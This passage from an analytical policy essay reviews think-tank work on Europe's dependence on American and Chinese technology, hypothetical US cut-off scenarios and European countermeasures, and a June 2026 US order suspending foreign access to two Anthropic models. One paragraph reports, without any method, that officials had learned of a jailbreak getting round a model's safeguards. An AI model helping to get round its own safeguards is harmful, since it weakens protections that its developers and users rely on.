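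Individual countries differ widely from the average. Dependence rose by 13.7 points in Finland, probably in part because Nokia's phone business collapsed, and by 7.2 in Sweden. It fell by 5.5 points in the Czech Republic and 17.3 in Serbia. Serbia, Norway and the United Kingdom are among the 16 countries, so the European score is not an EU average.

The index supports SWP authors' general claim that Europe depends heavily on foreign technology. It does not show whether a foreign government could cut off the supply or how quickly Europe could replace it, the questions that worry Voelsen and Paulus. Most of Paulus's examples would barely affect the score. The CVE database, for instance, is free for European users, so it does not appear in trade statistics.

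### New events or new authors?

American politics explains the change in SWP authors' position better than Europe's dependence does, since that dependence changed little between 2010 and 2023. Between the 2019 and 2022 Comments, both co-written by Bendiek, Joe Biden replaced Trump and showed interest in working with the EU. By 2026, with Trump back in office, she and Tobias Scholz were writing about managing strategic dependencies. Voelsen also changed his view. In 2018 he and Marcel Dickow called on Germany to work for international AI regulation, but by 2025 he thought Europe should plan without it.

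In December 2019, during Trump's first term, Bendiek and Schallbruch saw a transatlantic conflict of values but no threat to European democracy, so a change of president is not the whole explanation. The technology companies did not yet support Trump at that time, and his first administration brought antitrust cases against some of them, as Paulus and Voelsen note.

The authors' specialisms probably explain some of the difference in tone. Bendiek studies European integration and tends to see Europe as a large market that can set conditions for foreign companies. Paulus works on security and asks what an attacker could exploit. Bendiek might have written the 2025 papers in a less alarmed tone, but she would still have had to address the same threats from Washington.

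Lippert and Mair do not expect the old partnership with the United States to return, whoever succeeds Trump. A friendlier president might ease the pressure on Europe, but the election four years later could reverse the change. This is a strong objection to reviving the alliance of 2022, since Europe cannot replace its cloud services and software every time the United States changes president.

### How much weight should China have?

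The recent papers on digital dependence discuss China only briefly. Voelsen describes TikTok as no less problematic than the American platforms, but writes only a few lines about it. Paulus calls Europe's reliance on China, including for the rare earths used in chip production, "even more problematic" than its reliance on the United States, but does not explain why.

Nadine Godehardt and Christian Wirth give China much more attention in their chapter of the 2026 Research Paper. After the United States restricted exports of chip technology to China, China limited its exports of rare earths and related technologies, deliberately including those to Europe. This affected the renewable energy, car and defence industries. They conclude that Europe depends on both great powers and has to reduce both dependencies. They consider China as important as the United States in many areas, and complain that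 Trump's social media posts get more attention in European economic debates than China's five-year plans.

Godehardt and Wirth want Germany to "normalise" China, meaning that it should accept China as a great power and plan accordingly, not return to pre-pandemic relations. They also want Germany to work out where it still needs to cooperate with Beijing while it remains dependent. They expect little more than tactical cooperation from Washington. As in the third way of 2019, Europe would keep its distance from both powers, but the reasoning has changed. Bendiek and Schallbruch thought that interdependence made Europe safer, whereas Godehardt and Wirth describe the United States and China as exploiting that interdependence.

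Trade figures suggest that Europe depends on the United States and China in different ways. China accounted for 76 per cent of the EU's deficit in ICT goods between 2020 and 2023, according to *Digital trade trap?*, a policy brief from CASSIS, the Bonn research centre behind the index. Europeans spent about $529 billion more on Chinese products in those years than they earned from sales to China. Some of this money went on devices that American companies design and have assembled in China, so the figure overstates the role of Chinese companies.

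Dependence on the United States lies more in services and is harder to see in the statistics. The EU reported a $145 billion surplus in ICT goods and services in 2024, but American companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft run much of their European business from Ireland. Without Ireland, the EU had a combined deficit of $350 billion from 2022 to 2024. This correction is crude because it also excludes Irish companies, but foreign-owned companies produced 97 per cent of the Irish sector's value added in 2021.

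Voelsen and Paulus have a good reason to concentrate on the United States. An American company can switch off a cloud service in minutes, while a factory that receives no new rare earths can usually run on its stocks for a time. But China has already restricted supplies to Europe, whereas Paulus wrote in November 2025 that none of her three scenarios for the United States had come true. On that record, the recent digital papers give China too little weight.

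A European cloud would need computers, network equipment and electronic components, the goods in which CASSIS finds the EU's deficit most pronounced. If Europe built its own services quickly to escape American pressure, it might have to buy more hardware from China, which would give Beijing more leverage. Neither Voelsen nor Paulus examines this risk, and Godehardt and Wirth say little about digital technology beyond chips and raw materials.

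## What do SWP authors advise if Washington cuts off technology?

Paulus and Voelsen's chapter in the March 2026 Research Paper discusses weaponised dependence, in which one state uses another's reliance on its technology to force concessions. They advise Germany to make sure its government could keep functioning during a cut-off and to prepare ways to retaliate. European alternatives to American technology would take too long to help in the next crisis. Voelsen's 2025 SWP-Aktuell and Paulus's Comment of November 2025 suggest further remedies.

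### Covert pressure and open confrontation

Paulus and Voelsen imagine two crises. In the milder one, Washington demands that European forces secure a "peace treaty" for Ukraine that Trump and Putin negotiated alone, and that Greenland be sold for a symbolic price. The EU refuses. Over the following weeks, several German authorities lose access to their office software, and carmakers produce less because their cloud services fail. A social media campaign blames the German government. The Trump administration makes no public comment, but its diplomats tell Berlin to expect more unless it presses other EU members to give in.

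The open confrontation begins during a financial crisis, when a leaked chat shows senior Commission staff insulting Trump. US companies withhold software updates, and US Cyber Command exploits the unpatched flaws to hinder EU institutions. European companies have trouble using American cloud services, especially for AI. Washington also takes back control of ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's address system. Greenland's government websites then disappear, because a US company now administers them.

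These scenarios are thought experiments. Paulus and Voelsen consider open confrontation unlikely but give no probabilities. In her own Comment, Paulus thinks Washington is more likely to cut its cybersecurity funding or turn its attention from Europe to China than to use Europe's dependence as a weapon. A ministry can use the scenarios to check what would still work in a crisis without knowing how likely they are, but a finance minister deciding how much to spend on protection needs some idea of the odds.

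### Keeping the state running

For the short term, Paulus and Voelsen recommend generous cybersecurity budgets at every level of public administration, so that some protection remains even if many systems go without updates. They also want authorities to plan and rehearse analogue fallbacks. This is probably their most cost-effective advice, because a rehearsal would show officials how long an office can function without its American supplier, a question Voelsen left open in 2025.

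To counter disinformation, they want the Commission to monitor the large US platforms closely, so that it can quickly penalise any platform that breaks the law or ban it from the market. That may be difficult within the few weeks of their scenario, because the Commission would have to prove a violation and many misleading posts are legal.

Voelsen and Paulus give tougher advice on ICANN than Voelsen did a year earlier. In April 2025 he warned that if Washington took back control of ICANN, other states might leave the common address system and the global internet would break up. He suggested looking for international allies and exploring cooperation with California, where ICANN has its headquarters. He and Paulus now want Germany to push for moving the headquarters out of US jurisdiction. Germany can only argue for the move, because ICANN governs itself.

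Paulus proposes more specific steps for cybersecurity.

| What Europe needs | What Paulus proposes | Where things stood in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The CVE database of software flaws | The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or Germany's BSI pays for it | US funding extended for eleven months |
| Secure open-source software | Other EU countries join Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency or set up a European counterpart | The agency had €17 million in 2024 |
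| Military information on attackers | Germany joins the EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams | Twelve states took part; two missions, both in Moldova |
| Commercial information on attackers | Public buyers prefer European vendors, or a new law helps companies share incident data with the authorities | European vendors were small |
| Reports of new flaws | Germany protects security researchers from prosecution | The last government's bill failed with its coalition |

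Paulus would fund the database and open-source software first, because that would help in all three of her scenarios, even if Washington never turned hostile.

### Making a cut-off costly

Paulus and Voelsen also want Europe to be able to put pressure on Washington. European governments could recruit skilled technology workers, including from the United States. They could tax digital services, end contracts with US technology companies, and restrict or even ban American streaming and other entertainment services. In an open confrontation, they could nationalise the European operations of US companies, including data centres. Germany's export control office or the Council of the EU could also restrict exports that American industry needs, such as chipmaking equipment.

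Most of these steps are meant to make the companies' pact with Trump less attractive, so they work only if the companies can influence him. Some would also hurt Europe. A streaming ban would reduce American companies' revenue and deprive European viewers of little more than entertainment, but a public authority that cancelled its cloud contract in retaliation would lose the service it feared Washington would cut off. Recruitment takes years, and nationalised data centres would give a government buildings and servers but probably not the updates and engineers that keep them running.

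European measures could also escalate the conflict. Voelsen expected in 2025 that Trump might answer European firmness with higher tariffs or less security cooperation. He and Paulus accept that Washington would probably treat their measures as an affront, and conclude that Europe should prepare and fund them in advance. That is a good answer for fallbacks and security budgets, which threaten nobody, but it is less convincing for the counter-pressure. They reserve nationalisation for an open confrontation, but otherwise do not say which American action should trigger which response. Without such a plan, 27 governments would have to agree on one during a crisis.

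### The dependency dividend

In the long run, Paulus and Voelsen want Europe to rely less on American technology. They suggest investing in infrastructure (from undersea cables to power for AI data centres), supporting open-source projects and start-ups, using public contracts strategically, and partnering with countries such as Japan. In an earlier paper, Voelsen writes that applying the GDPR uniformly across Europe would help European companies.

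Europe has so far avoided most of this spending. Paulus and Voelsen call the savings from relying on US technology the "dependency dividend" and ask whether it is still a good deal. They estimate neither the dividend nor the cost of giving it up, so readers cannot answer the question from their chapter.

In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Simon Grimm and a colleague say they think relying on American software has been a fairly good deal for Europe. They argue that Google made a lot of money but Europeans got Maps, Gmail and Search, and that Washington has no more control over AI models than over other American software. But for most of the twenty years of this arrangement, Europe could count on a friendly government in Washington, so the period is a poor guide to how much a serious dispute would hurt Europe.

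The objection about cost is strongest where Europe would have to compete with the largest AI developers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) puts Meta's planned investment for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and notes that Meta's models still lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Paulus's proposals are far cheaper. Even ten times the Sovereign Tech Agency's budget would be only €170 million.

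### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, eleven weeks after the Research Paper came out, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

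Fable 5 had been generally available for only a few days, while Mythos 5 was restricted to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely, MeriTalk reported. Access returned from 1 July.

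Many European politicians treated the order as an attack. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees. According to press reports he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. US export law let officials quickly stop foreigners from using a model, but they had no equally clear power over Americans. The order therefore singled out foreigners, probably because of the law available, not because of a plan against Europe.

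Anselm Küsters, in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, sees the ban as more of a geopolitical signal than a necessary security measure. He points out that every leading model is vulnerable to jailbreaks to some extent. That makes the official reason look weak, but it does not show that Europe was the target. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The request fits a general concern about powerful models better than a dispute with Europe.

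| | Covert pressure in Paulus and Voelsen's chapter | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on Europe | A Ukraine settlement and Greenland | None known |
| Who loses access | European authorities and companies | All customers, including Americans |
| What stops working | Office software and cloud services | Two AI models |
| Washington's public explanation | None | National security |

The episode does support the chapter on one important point. The US government needed only a legal order to stop a service within hours. Anthropic obeyed, although it publicly disagreed and had been feuding with the administration. In November 2025 Paulus had already warned that Washington could use export restrictions to deny Europe American security software, as it had once done with encryption.

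The damage was probably limited. AI Frontiers argued at the time that most European users could switch to other models and that public administrations did not yet rely heavily on American AI. Cyber defence was the exception, because banks, hospitals and network operators could have used the withdrawn models to find security flaws before attackers did.

Paulus and Voelsen do not explain how governments should find out whether a disruption is deliberate before they retaliate. In this episode, European politicians blamed Washington within hours for a measure that was probably not aimed at them. Had the EU already prepared a streaming ban, it might have come under pressure to use it. The cause would be even harder to establish in Paulus and Voelsen's covert scenario, because a deliberate disruption could look much like an ordinary technical failure.

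Paulus and Voelsen could not have considered the episode in their chapter. SWP's *Research Cluster Cybersecurity and Digital Policy* lists the publications of Paulus's research cluster up to October 2026, and none of the titles mention the episode. Other SWP researchers may have commented on it elsewhere.

### Does American AI need Europe?

Six days after the order, Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026) argued in *Europe's AI Strategy*, a paper for the German think tank Dezernat Zukunft, that Europe was worrying about the wrong danger. They accept that Washington can delay the most capable models, but think it cannot cut Europe off from American AI in general without ruining the companies that make it.

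They estimate that, to earn their expected return, the AI companies would need about $800 a month from each of 220 million office workers in the United States and the industrial countries that cooperate with it on security. If the companies could sell only to the 70 million in the United States, they would need $2,400 a month from each, or $3,000 if a fifth of those jobs disappeared. The companies currently earn $46 a month per person.

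The figures show that a permanent cut-off would be very expensive, but they overstate Europe's bargaining power because the comparison removes every foreign market at once, including those of allies outside Europe. If Washington cut off Europe alone, the companies would lose less. Sigl-Glöckner and her co-authors admit that the $800 already looks hard to reach, so the business model might fail even with European customers.

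Paulus and Voelsen's covert scenario, in which Washington interrupts a few services for a few weeks and threatens to do more, would also cost the companies much less than a general ban. A company may want to keep its European customers, but Anthropic had no choice when Washington issued its order in June. The administration's own wish to sell American AI abroad may be a stronger restraint. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) thinks the order damaged that goal.

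Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues write that any model built into a company's work can give the US government leverage, and they want Europe to develop its own leverage in hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the latest chips. Paulus and Voelsen also list chip equipment among the exports that Europe could restrict.

ASML gives Europe powerful leverage, but it is hard to use. The company itself depends on American supplies, and in 2019 Washington prevented it from selling EUV machines to China. Since a single Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, Europe might also have to withhold machines from Taiwan to hurt American AI companies. Halting new deliveries would not stop the machines already in use. Europe could use ASML to deter a long confrontation, but this leverage would hardly help it restore a ministry's office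 software within a week.

### What governments have done

European governments had begun to act before the chapter appeared. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron promised to reduce dependence on the United States and China. The summit produced a declaration on digital sovereignty, and the Commission opened DMA investigations into large American cloud providers the same day, according to *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)*, a report by the news service German Foreign Policy.

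The same report describes an earlier attempt, Gaia-X, a consortium founded in 2019 to build a decentralised European cloud. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021, and the German software company Nextcloud left in 2025. Many of the consortium's partners had preferred to stay with established, mostly American servers.

In June 2026 the Commission presented a sovereignty package with an open-source strategy, a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* ("The EU is looking for digital sovereignty"), explains that CADA would define four levels of sovereign cloud. The highest, for data especially important to security, would exclude non-European providers, while the lowest would set only a few conditions. If a ministry's everyday office software fell under a lower level, it could still run on an American cloud,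 and Paulus and Voelsen's covert scenario would remain possible.

The Commission has also used its own purchasing power, as Paulus and Voelsen recommend. In April 2026 it gave cloud contracts to four consortia of mainly European providers. European providers hold only 13 per cent of the EU cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 per cent. CADA would speed up the construction of data centres without restricting who may build them, so the American companies could benefit most. In November 2026 Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions on the law.

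On AI, the Commission has moved closer to Dezernat Zukunft's view. The Commission's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, were supposed to help Europe train its own leading models. But in September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most from it, and emphasised industrial use.

Europe would then still need access to American models. In July the Commission published an action plan that aims to create "structured mechanisms" for such access, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The blog post *G7 „Trusted Partners“ für KI* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that the June order also led the G7 to discuss a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Such a scheme would help European cyber defenders, but Washington could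 presumably revoke a partner's status.

Germany is pursuing two different policies. Kaufmann reported in June (*Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, 2026) that the German AI research centre DFKI had agreed with the French institute Inria to set up a joint AI centre. But the government has also courted Nvidia and Amazon as investors. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026) ("Becoming digitally sovereign through more dependence?"), Markus Beckedahl attributes this to a belief, which he considers absurd, that enough American data centres in Germany would make the two economies too entangled for Washington to do any harm.

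There is a serious case for the government's approach. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies short of computing power would have good reason to protect their access to Europe if they ran their models there, and American data centres in Germany would also give Berlin something to nationalise. But the order of 12 June applied to users by nationality, wherever they were, so hosting Fable 5 in Frankfurt would not have kept it available to a German ministry.
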